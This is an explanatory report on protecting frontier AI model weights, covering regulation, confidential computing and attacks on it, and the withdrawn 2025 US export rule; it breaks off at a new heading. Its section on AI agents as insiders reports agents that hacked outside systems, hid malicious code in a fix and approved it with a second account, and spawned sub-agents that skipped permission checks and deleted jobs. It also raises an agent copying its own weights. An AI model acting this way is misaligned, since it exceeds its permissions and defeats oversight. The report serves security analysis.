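Anthropic acknowledged in August, according to rud.is, that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop the most sophisticated insiders and state attackers. It expects the job to get harder because developers keep adding data centres run by different providers, some with weaker security than others, and because model capabilities are improving faster than defences. Stealing weights may also become more attractive as developers defend against distillation by checking customers more strictly and making answers less useful for training.

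### Outside checks and legal duties

Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also demand a review, but had not done so as of August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether they work.

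Outside reviewers can disagree with a developer's assessment. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, received non-public material on one section of the February report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk. That section dealt with automated research rather than weight security.

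Some developers now also have legal duties. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish their safety and security practices.

| Rule | Duty on weight security | Incident reports | Who checks |
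|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Name the attackers the security should stop, and adopt listed measures or equivalents | Serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within 5 days | European AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Publish how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | Theft of weights that leads to injury or death, within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general |
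| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish much the same information | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |

The European code has the most extensive measures. They include a register of every place where weights are stored, encryption, background checks on staff who could access the weights, and independent security reviews. The code exempts models less capable than one already available for download.

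California sets no minimum standard. A company must publish its approach and can face penalties for not following it, but a weak approach is lawful if the company describes it accurately. The largest developers also send the state regular assessments of the risks from their internal use of models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that a single adviser at the Office of Emergency Services reviews these assessments and cannot order changes. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but companies opposed it. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but they will check only whether companies follow their own plans.

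SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of its weights unless someone is hurt, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model and use it in secret for years without the developer having to report it. By the time anyone traced an injury to the stolen copy, it would be too late to contain it.

Members of Congress have tried to get more information by letter. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) describes letters that senators sent to nine companies in April, asking how they vet staff with privileged access and how many Chinese nationals can reach their weights. The senators also asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese theft of their models and whether they had policies for telling the government about security threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The question about nationality covers only part of the risk, because a foreign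 intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee from any country. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to five companies about weight security on 30 September.

### Thefts that have become public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of frontier weights, and the known security breaches since then have not involved stolen weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to several models. These included the unreleased Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors could send prompts to the model but never reached its weights, so revoking the key ended their access.

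The best-known criminal case also involved trade secrets other than weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had uploaded hundreds of confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its models. They would have helped a rival build a similar data centre, but could not have given it a working copy of any Google model.

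According to the indictment, Ding pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. He started in May 2022, and Google discovered the uploads only around the end of 2023. Such files would be too small to trigger an egress limit. The case also shows how long an employee can go unnoticed, even at a company with a large security team.

Anthropic was also slow to notice some of its own models' behaviour. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to The Next Web, the companies themselves disclosed every such incident that summer,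 and regulators caught none of them.

A theft becomes public only if someone detects it and then discloses it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten thefts had taken place, that each had a 30% chance of being detected, and that the victim had a 30% chance of disclosing a theft once it was detected. Each theft would then have a 9% chance of becoming public, and the chance that none of the ten did would be 0.91^10, or 39%.

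Someone who stole weights and posted them online or sold cheap access to the model would probably attract attention, so the lack of known cases suggests that thefts of this kind are rare. It is weaker evidence about theft by intelligence agencies, which would have strong reasons to keep their copies secret.

### AI agents as insiders

Developers now also have to protect the weights from their own models. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, write code and run jobs inside the companies that make them, so they need accounts and permissions, much as employees do. Anthropic's goals for 2027 include using AI to look for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)".

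An agent could cause a theft in several ways. A dishonest employee might direct it to copy files, or an outside attacker might take control of it by hiding instructions in a document it reads. To finish a task, the agent might also take a harmful step that nobody requested. An agent that escaped its restrictions might be able to copy its own weights to an outside server, although no developer has reported that happening.

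The summer's incidents made the last two possibilities harder to dismiss. In July the UK AI Security Institute ran one security test 122 times with several models that had internet access and no active safeguards. In ten runs, rud.is reports, the models took unauthorised action against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside it, then used a second account to make the fix look approved.

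Two-person approval works only if the approvals come from two independent people. An agent that controlled two employees' accounts could approve its own request unless each approval required something it could not operate, such as a physical key that a person has to touch. Egress limits and blocked outgoing connections apply to both agents and people because they do not depend on identity or motive.

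Pre-release tests may not show which agents are likely to behave this way. Anthropic wrote in its later assessment of the July incidents that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but still finds the most worrying cases hard to identify in advance.

Anthropic's internal monitoring also had gaps. In an incident it described in August, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was recording what these agents did, and staff learned of them only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. If an agent had copied a file instead, there would have been no missing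 jobs to alert staff.

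## Keeping weights encrypted on hardware someone else owns

Anthropic can require a second employee's approval before an engineer reads Claude's weights, but it has far less control over technicians in a cloud company's data centre. Developers use other companies' data centres because they need more chips than they own, or because some customers want faster answers or must keep their data in their own country. The owner controls the doors, the machines and the software that starts them, and the local government may be able to give the owner orders. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an AI developer's hosted service, the company that supplies the machines can ordinarily read anything in their memory.

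A chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so encrypting the files on disk does not protect them during use. Methods of calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The paper describes a design based on confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated while in use so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

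### From an encrypted file to a running model

Before sending the weights to the host, the developer encrypts them with a data key, k, and then encrypts k with a master key, m:

encrypted file = E(k, weights)

wrapped key = E(m, k)

The host can store both results. The master key stays in a key service, a system that uses keys on request without revealing them. The service only has to decrypt k, typically 32 bytes, rather than terabytes of weights.

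The host then starts a program called a loader inside a protected area of the processor, known as a trusted execution environment. The hardware stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading its memory. The loader's code contains no secrets, so the developer and the host can both inspect it. As the loader starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of its code and of the software beneath it. Changing a single character of the code would change the fingerprint.

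The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the protected area, can decrypt it. The hardware puts the fingerprint and the public key into a short signed document called the attestation.

The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If both checks succeed, it decrypts k with the master key, re-encrypts it with the loader's public key and sends the result back. This message travels over the host's network, but the host cannot read it. The loader recovers k, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have protected areas of their own and can receive the weights in encrypted form.

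Someone who steals a disk or takes over the server's operating system gets only encrypted weights. According to Jain and colleagues, this protection slows the model's answers by roughly 10% to 20%, and most models still run without it. *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to their commercial services. It also reports a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems ready for daily use.

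### What the developer still has to trust

The key service cannot inspect the machine directly, so it relies on the hardware's signature. Anyone who obtained a valid signing key could forge an attestation for an unprotected computer. The developer also has to trust the firmware, the built-in software that helps start the machine and measure what is running. A flaw in the firmware could cause the machine to report the expected fingerprint while running a different program. Someone could also tamper with the hardware before it reaches the data centre.

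The approved software is another risk, because the loader has to read the weights to run the model. A bug or hidden back door could leak them over the connection meant for answers. The developer and the host each have reason to distrust a loader the other built, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that both compile the same published code and check that the results match.

An approved program can also turn out to have a flaw years later. Its attestation would still be genuine, so a host could start the old version and use the flaw to read the weights. The developer has to remove retired programs from the approved list to prevent this.

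Where the key service runs affects who can reach the keys. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but it gives the host physical access to the machines that hold the keys. An attacker who stole the developer's administrator login could also change the rules to give themselves permission to decrypt. The developer can instead run a key service on its own machines, perhaps in another country. The developer then has to secure that service and write the software that checks attestations, and a mistake in either could expose the weights. For its two highest security levels, RAND wants the key created and kept inside the protected area. This keeps the key away from both companies' staff, but leaves the host's hardware as the key's only protection.

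Protection also has to cover every machine that handles the weights. Jain and colleagues note that Nvidia's encrypted connections extend across one rack of accelerators at most, and that a single unprotected machine breaks the guarantee for a model spread over many. Inside the accelerators, the weights are stored in memory unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The hardware instead controls which programs may read them.

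### The attacks of late 2025

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, published in June 2025, listed physical attacks and forged attestations among its risks. By the end of October, researchers had published three physical attacks on protected processors. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on machines with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published a few weeks later, worked on the newer DDR5.

| Attack | Memory | What it exposed |
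|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Secrets protected by Intel's SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Memory protected by SGX, which the researchers could read and change |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX, and signing keys inside a protected AMD machine |

All three attacks require physical access to the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). That report says the attack takes three minutes, while a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says it takes about 15 minutes.

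Earlier work put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could do it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. The forum post gives the same cost for the earlier work that *TEE.fail* extended.

Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine that still had the highest trust rating. The keys let them sign attestations for computers that had no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check with an attestation from a different computer while running work unprotected on an accelerator. They did not report stealing a commercial model's weights, but a key service that accepted such a forgery would release k.

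Stricter attestation alone would not prevent this kind of theft. In another test, Chuang and colleagues extracted a secret directly from the protected area of a blockchain program without a forged attestation. An attacker could extract the key to a set of weights in the same way while the loader is using it.

The chip makers do not plan to fix the problem. Intel said of WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended a feature on some newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel's later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists those same processor families as affected by the TEE.fail attack and repeats that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel told the researchers that a software update cannot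 change the memory encryption on existing chips. AMD also considers the attack out of scope and plans no firmware update, according to the forum post.

### When the attacker owns the building

A burglar who wanted to attack a server this way would first have to get past the guards and then take over the operating system, but the building's owner employs the guards and installs the operating system. He also has as long as he likes, and can switch off a camera or report that a server is away for repair. A government attacker can afford much better equipment than $1,000 will buy.

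Chuang and colleagues point out that the makers designed these server processors for data centres where the operator provides physical security, but many customers use them so that they don't have to trust the operator. The chip makers' position is reasonable for a company worried about hackers who break in over the internet, but it offers little to a developer worried about its host. RAND's two highest security levels call for protected areas that resist physical attack, and Intel and AMD do not promise that resistance.

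Having many machines also helps the host. A developer might have weights on 10,000 of the host's servers, but the host needs to extract the key from only one. Using a different data key at each site would not limit the damage much, because every site's file decrypts to the same weights.

The remedies some blockchain projects have adopted work best against outsiders. Their software checks that a processor is in a known data centre, or accepts only specific processors whose locations it has already confirmed. This stops someone from attacking a processor at home and using its keys to join the network. A developer that distrusts its host gains much less, because the check would only confirm that the server is in the host's building. Intel advises customers to find out who controls the machines they rely on, but this helps only if they trust whoever controls them.

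The developer could keep its own guards or inspectors at the site, seal the servers and replace any machine that someone has opened. A host government could order the inspectors out, but these measures would make it harder to attack a server without the developer finding out. If the developer detected an attack, it could stop releasing keys.

### Scrambling the weights in accelerator memory

Jain and colleagues' CloakLM software is designed to protect weights that sit unencrypted in accelerator memory. Serving software normally stores weights in large contiguous blocks, which makes it fairly easy to reconstruct a model from a raw copy of the memory. CloakLM scatters the weights in random order and can reshuffle them while the model runs. The serving software keeps a record of their locations, which someone who copies only the memory would not have. CloakLM also fills the connection between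 the main processor and the accelerator with dummy traffic, which slows down anyone copying data through it.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM by copying an accelerator's memory and trying to rebuild the model. They rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time with it. The memory is divided into 2 MB pages, so 64 MB fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) orders. An attacker who could tell which pages belonged together would have far fewer orders to try, so a better method might succeed.

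The dummy traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. The delay might matter to an intruder who fears discovery, but not to a host who has months to make the copy.

CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of the model's answers. Shuffling took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and the dummy traffic made the model slower to load. Jain and colleagues report about 1.1 seconds of extra loading time per gigabyte, but their measurements, such as 9.1 seconds for 8 billion parameters, fit that rate only if each weight takes up one byte. At two bytes, the rate would be about 0.6 seconds per gigabyte. Even at the higher rate, a 2-terabyte model would take about 37 minutes longer to load, a short delay for a model that then runs for weeks.

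The largest model in these tests had 30 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues tested an attack that taps the physical connection by simulating the equipment in software, and they used a small classifier instead of a language model. CloakLM reduced the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, the same as guessing randomly between its two possible answers.

A more serious limit is that CloakLM assumes the server's operating system and drivers are trustworthy. A hostile host could use them to read the record of where the weights are. CloakLM therefore cannot replace confidential computing in someone else's building, but it could complement it. Confidential computing would protect the software that holds the record, and CloakLM would make a physical copy of the accelerator's memory harder to use. Jain and colleagues present CloakLM as a way to make theft harder and do not claim that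 it keeps the weights secret.

### Secure weight modules

*AI Security Priorities* proposes building a secure weight module, a new tamper-resistant device that would both store the weights and run the model. It would take in prompts and return answers, but would have no command for reading the weights. It would also have no operating system or drivers to attack. If someone tried to open it, it would erase its secrets.

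Banks and cloud companies already guard encryption keys with similar devices, but those contain fairly simple chips, whereas a weight module would need something close to a full AI accelerator inside a sealed case. One suggested design would write the weights once into a separate part of memory, with fixed connections that let the chip use them in calculations but provide no path for reading them out. Because such a chip would do only one job, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it behaves as intended, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor.

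Nobody has built the complete module, and the paper predicts that production is several years away. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop a case that can withstand a state attacker. The paper suggests a target of less than 10% lost performance but does not settle who would hold the keys. In current systems the hardware vendor holds them by default, which may not suit a developer or government that distrusts the vendor's country.

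The experts consulted for the paper ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among security projects and the module eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI developers. Neither technology would stop distillation, because the model still has to send out answers. The paper suggests limiting the detail in those answers or adding a little random noise, but describes the problem as unsolved.

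### What withdrawing a key can do

A developer in a dispute with a host can configure its key service to reject further requests from that site. The effect depends on where the weights are at that moment.

| Where the weights are | After the developer withdraws the key |
|---|---|
| Encrypted on the host's disks | The host keeps the files but cannot read them |
| Loaded on a protected server that is running | The model keeps working until the server restarts |
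| Decrypted outside the protected area | Nothing changes |

A running server has already received k and no longer needs the key service, so switching the service off does not immediately stop the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when a server has to load a particularly risky model, which gives attackers fewer chances to request a key.

The developer could write the loader to erase the weights unless it received fresh permission every day. A site that lost permission would stop within 24 hours, provided the loader had a clock that the host could not turn back. A broken cable or a fault in the permission system would also shut down the site, so the developer would have to balance control against reliability.

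The encrypted files remain a risk even after the developer withdraws the key. A host can keep them, hoping to obtain the key later or break the encryption, perhaps with a future quantum computer. By then the model would probably have little commercial value, but an intelligence agency might still want it if its owner had trained it on secret material.

If the host has already extracted k, changing or destroying the master key makes no difference, because the host can use k to decrypt its old copy of the file. But the developer can still refuse to send its next model. Frontier developers release better models every few months, so a secret copy would soon be outdated, and the host would need the developer's trust again to get a newer model.

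## The 2025 American rule on storing weights abroad

A developer can stop sending models to a foreign host it distrusts, but its government may want a say in whether the host receives any in the first place. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the United States tried to set one policy for every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the first American export controls on model weights. It also set detailed requirements that foreign data centres had to meet before storing the weights, including patrols by guards.

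The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It never enforced the 2025 rule and formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026. The rule is still the most detailed published attempt to define approved custody of weights.

### Why BIS wanted to control the files

BIS reasoned that an adversary could get weights of this quality only by copying them or by training its own on thousands of advanced chips. Chip export controls already made training harder, and BIS added a licence requirement for weights to make copying harder too.

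Because nobody can recall a copied file, BIS worried about even a single diversion, for example to a terrorist organisation. But a complete export ban would have hurt American developers, who may need copies of their models in other countries to serve customers there well. BIS therefore tried to control where the copies went and who ran the sites that stored them. It placed no new limits on API access, so customers abroad could keep paying to use the models remotely.

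### Which weights needed a licence

The EAR give each kind of controlled item a code, an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The new ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. It would take 50,000 chips, each averaging 400 trillion operations a second, about 58 days to do that many. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. BIS did not control models below this threshold because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers had their own.

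Published weights were exempt whatever their size. BIS judged that, for the time being, their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer therefore needed a licence to send a controlled model to one bank in Warsaw, but not to post the same files for anyone in the world to download. However, a developer that sells access to a model has little reason to publish its weights.

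A company could also download published weights, train them further and keep the new weights secret. Those weights stayed exempt if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 10²⁶ operations, the allowance would be 2.5 × 10²⁵. Most fine-tuning uses far less. But Cursor's figures imply that it used about three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base model. A company that did the same to a published model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and kept the new weights secret, would have needed a licence to export them.

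BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since nobody would bother to divert a closed model if a better one was free. Exporters could decide for themselves whether a model qualified or ask BIS for a ruling. The control on any particular model would have lapsed once open-weight models overtook it. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, American government evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July they judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. With a lag that short, a closed model would have needed a licence for little more than half a year.

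### Weights made abroad and who could receive them

The rule also applied to weights that no American had made. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims control over some goods that other countries make with American technology. BIS in effect treated weights as a product of the data centre that trained them. Any closed model above the threshold fell under the EAR if the chips or servers that produced it did. A French developer that trained such a model in France would have had to follow American rules when it sent the weights to Brazil, even if it had trained the model further on chips from elsewhere.

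An exporter's obligations depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters. BIS listed 18 countries that it considered low-risk: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union.

| Headquarters of the recipient and its parent company | Where it would store the weights | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
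| United States or a listed country | Abroad, except in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo | No licence, if the site met the security conditions |
| United States or a listed country | Macau or an embargoed country, such as China | A licence |
| Anywhere else | Anywhere abroad | A licence, which BIS would normally refuse |

In one part of its explanation of the rule, BIS said it would apply a presumption of denial to every application involving weights, but the binding text applied that presumption only to recipients headquartered outside the listed countries.

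Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. BIS exempted permanent employees of companies from the United States and the listed countries, so a Chinese engineer on OpenAI's staff would not have needed a licence to work with its weights. BIS was more concerned about rented computers. If an American cloud company trained a controlled model for the US subsidiary of, say, an Indian company, BIS expected the cloud company to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad. If it ignored the risk, it might have helped its customer break the law.

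### What an approved data centre had to do

BIS wrote its conditions for foreign sites into an existing programme, Data Center Validated End User (VEU), which let approved operators receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The conditions fill 19 paragraphs of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. The paragraphs on basic security, AI-specific security and staff (14, 15 and 18) also applied to companies that received weights without a licence, even if they had not joined the programme.

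Under paragraph 8, an operator could store controlled weights in a listed country, or in most other countries if a company from a listed country owned or operated the site and the site met those three security paragraphs. An Indian company could therefore win approval to install large numbers of advanced chips in India but could not keep a controlled model's weights in its own data centre there, although Microsoft could have kept them in one nearby. A local firm could still have owned the building if a company from a listed country operated the site.

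Paragraph 7 prohibited operators from training controlled models outside the listed countries, or for customers from outside them, unless BIS gave permission. It allowed fine-tuning that used up to 25% as many operations as the original training. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could therefore be fine-tuned with up to 5 × 10²⁵ more, half the threshold for control. BIS did not specify whether several rounds of fine-tuning counted together.

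For basic security, paragraph 14 required the measures associated with FedRAMP High, the American government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. It added nine controls from the NIST catalogue that RAND later used for its SL3 proposal. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. The server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, although BIS did not explain how a company could stop the local government from doing so.

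Paragraph 15 required operators to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and to log how people used the model. Paragraph 18 required them to vet everyone who could enter without an escort, by employment history rather than nationality. Operators had to reject anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country, and to look more closely at people who had worked for companies from those countries. Operators also had to run a programme to detect insider threats.

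BIS could inspect the site and its records, which the operator had to keep for five years. An operator that broke the conditions could lose its approval in one country or everywhere, and could be refused future chips and licences.

### The six-month test

Paragraph 15 also limited how fast data could leave. The operator had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, such as a customer's API or an engineer's remote login. It then had to work out how fast each interface needed to send data for its legitimate purpose and cap it at that rate.

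The rule was stricter if the cap would let someone extract the weights in six months or less. The interface then had to be a narrow, well-defined API, such as one for inference or fine-tuning, and the operator had to review it thoroughly and secure it against model extraction.

Six months is about 15.77 million seconds, so for a 2-terabyte file the limit is

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,770,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes a second

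or 127 kilobytes a second. If a token of English text averages four bytes, that is about 32,000 tokens a second. The last column of the table shows how many answers a service could write at once at that rate, if each appeared at 17 tokens a second, an ordinary conversational speed.

| Size of the file to extract | Rate that takes six months | Tokens a second | Answers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 127 KB a second | 32,000 | 1,900 |
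| 0.5 terabytes (the same model at 4 bits per weight) | 32 KB a second | 7,900 | 470 |
| 0.25 terabytes (2 terabytes compressed eightfold) | 16 KB a second | 4,000 | 230 |

A popular service would easily exceed these limits. The service in Brown and colleagues' study of weight theft, for example, sends 3 terabytes of text a day, or about 35 megabytes a second, which is some 270 times the limit for a 2-terabyte file. Such a service would have had to use a narrow, reviewed API, but a service that sells answers normally already uses one.

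The test would probably have mattered more for staff. A remote login usually lets an engineer run almost any command, so the operator would have had to keep its transfer speed below 127 kilobytes a second or replace it with a more limited form of access. That speed is ample for typing commands and reading logs, but a thief would need six months to copy the weights.

The wording left gaps. BIS did not specify whether operators should assume that a thief would compress the file, although eightfold compression would cut the permitted rate for a 2-terabyte file from 127 to 16 kilobytes a second. The test also applied to each interface separately. An interface capped at 100 kilobytes a second would pass, but ten of them together could leak the file in 23 days, and the paragraph did not require the operator to combine their rates. It is also unclear how an operator could send a full copy to another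 approved site, as paragraph 8 allowed, since a thief could use any link fast enough for that transfer.

### What an auditor could check

An assessor visiting once a year could have confirmed many of these conditions. Windows, guards and ownership papers are easy to inspect. The assessor could also have read the network settings, tried to send data faster than the cap and compared the list of people with access against their vetting files.

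Establishing that no other copy existed would have been much harder. Operators had to report their advanced chips at each site to BIS twice a year, but the supplement required no similar report of how many copies of the weights they held or where. The annual visit was also infrequent for models that may lead the field for only a few months.

The supplement itself also did not require hardware that hides the weights from the site's operator. BIS relied instead on choosing operators from friendly countries. That may have been reasonable, since attacks on protected processors succeeded later that year, but it would not have helped if a building's local owner wanted a copy.

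The threat of losing approval is probably enough to make a large cloud company follow the rules, since losing it would have hurt any operator that wanted more chips. The loss would have mattered little to a government that had already taken the weights and did not expect to receive another model.

Distillation was almost entirely outside the rule. BIS deliberately left API access open, and paragraph 7 confirmed that operators could sell it. The rate limits would not have prevented distillation either, because they were based on the size of a weight file, and a useful set of answers is much smaller. At 32,000 tokens a second, an interface that just passed the six-month test could send the 4.3 billion tokens used to train the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 in about a day and a half. The requirement to log model use might have helped an operator spot such a customer, but BIS set no standard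 for what counted as suspicious.

### Counting operations instead of measuring ability

BIS used the number of training operations as a stand-in for what a model can do. It argued that, for a fixed architecture, more computing power generally produces a better model. The measure would also let developers know in advance whether a model would need a licence, because they set a computing budget before training. Tests of ability come only after training, and people disagree about which tests to use.

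But architectures and training methods change. RAND's figures imply that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. A developer could then build an equally capable model and export it freely. BIS noted that secret improvements let closed developers get more ability out of the same computing power, though it used this to explain why open-weight models were behind.

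Better training methods also created a problem for the exemption meant to keep the rule up to date. BIS described it as covering closed models less powerful than the best published one, but under the legal text, a closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published model. Suppose an old closed model took 10²⁶ operations to train, and a new open-weight model matches it after only 1.25 × 10²⁵. Read literally, the text would keep it under export controls even though anyone could download an equivalent, because the old model's training had used more operations than were now necessary.

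BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available. Testing models directly for dangerous abilities would avoid these problems, but a government would have to choose the tests and run them on each new model quickly enough for its developer to plan exports.

### Objections and replies

Large American technology companies disagreed about the rule. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, several prominent firms complained that it held back American business without addressing the security concerns, while other AI companies publicly supported it. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) reports that some industry leaders predicted the rule would weaken America's competitive advantage and others praised its limits on what adversaries could get.

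Most of the commercial cost would probably have come from the chip restrictions, which included a cap on the computing power each country outside the list could buy. The control on weights would have blocked fewer sales, because developers of the best closed models rarely hand over the weights. It would mainly have affected which data centres they chose, but an American developer could still have used those of an American cloud company in most of the world.

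Critics can answer that a customer who wants to run a model on its own machines would choose a Chinese one. According to Mondaq, Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, by mid-2026. The rule cannot have caused this, because BIS was not enforcing it at the time, and many of those users presumably wanted a low price. Still, the figure suggests that buyers refused an American model's weights would have had alternatives.

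Foreign governments had a different complaint, about how the rule ranked them. When BIS explained why it would drop the rule, it cited the diplomatic harm of giving partner countries "second-tier" status, along with burdens on industry and stifled innovation, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were not on the list. Poland, a NATO ally, was in the same group as countries with no defence ties to the United States. A Polish company that wanted a controlled model's weights could have expected a refusal, while a German competitor could have received them without a licence.

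A government in such a country could have its chip allowance doubled by giving Washington security assurances, and local companies could apply to run approved data centres if the two governments had an agreement. But neither step changed the presumption against sending weights to those companies, and either government could cancel the agreement. BIS's main defence was that any export, even to an ally with good controls, carries some risk of theft, and that nobody can reverse a theft of weights. This supports strict security at every site, but it is a weaker argument for treating Poland differently from Germany, because a well-run site in Warsaw could meet the same conditions as one in Berlin.

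### The rule's withdrawal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to comply with its three security paragraphs on stored weights. Neither deadline took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule, and Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

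The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, including detailed security requirements for storing weights in countries such as Brazil, although the government had said it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this left companies unsure which parts still applied, because some repeated or reinforced older BIS guidance.

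BIS formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and also restricted foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the provisions removed, including ECCN 4E091, the claim over weights made abroad, the licence exemption for recipients from listed countries and the Data Center VEU programme. Because BIS never enforced the conditions, nobody learned whether auditors could have applied the six-month test or how many sites would have passed it.

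BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. American controls can therefore still affect where a developer keeps its weights, because running the model requires chips at the same site.

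## American licences since 2025: the Gulf, Anthropic's models and remote access

BIS never enforced its 2025 rule on weights, but American officials used chip licences, a letter to Anthropic and a rule about rented computing power to influence where weights went and who could use them.

| Action | Chips | Weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf licences, and the UAE rule of July 2026 | Need a licence, except for approved entities | No published condition | All end users of licence-free chips must be approved entities |
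| H200 rule for China, January 2026 | Need a licence, which BIS considers case by case | Limits on passing on weights trained on rented chips | Buyers must screen remote users |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Not covered | Covered as part of the model | Foreign persons may use the models only under a licence |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Need a licence for some foreign data centres | Earlier control removed | Limits on renting chips to companies from China and other listed countries |

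### Chips for the Gulf

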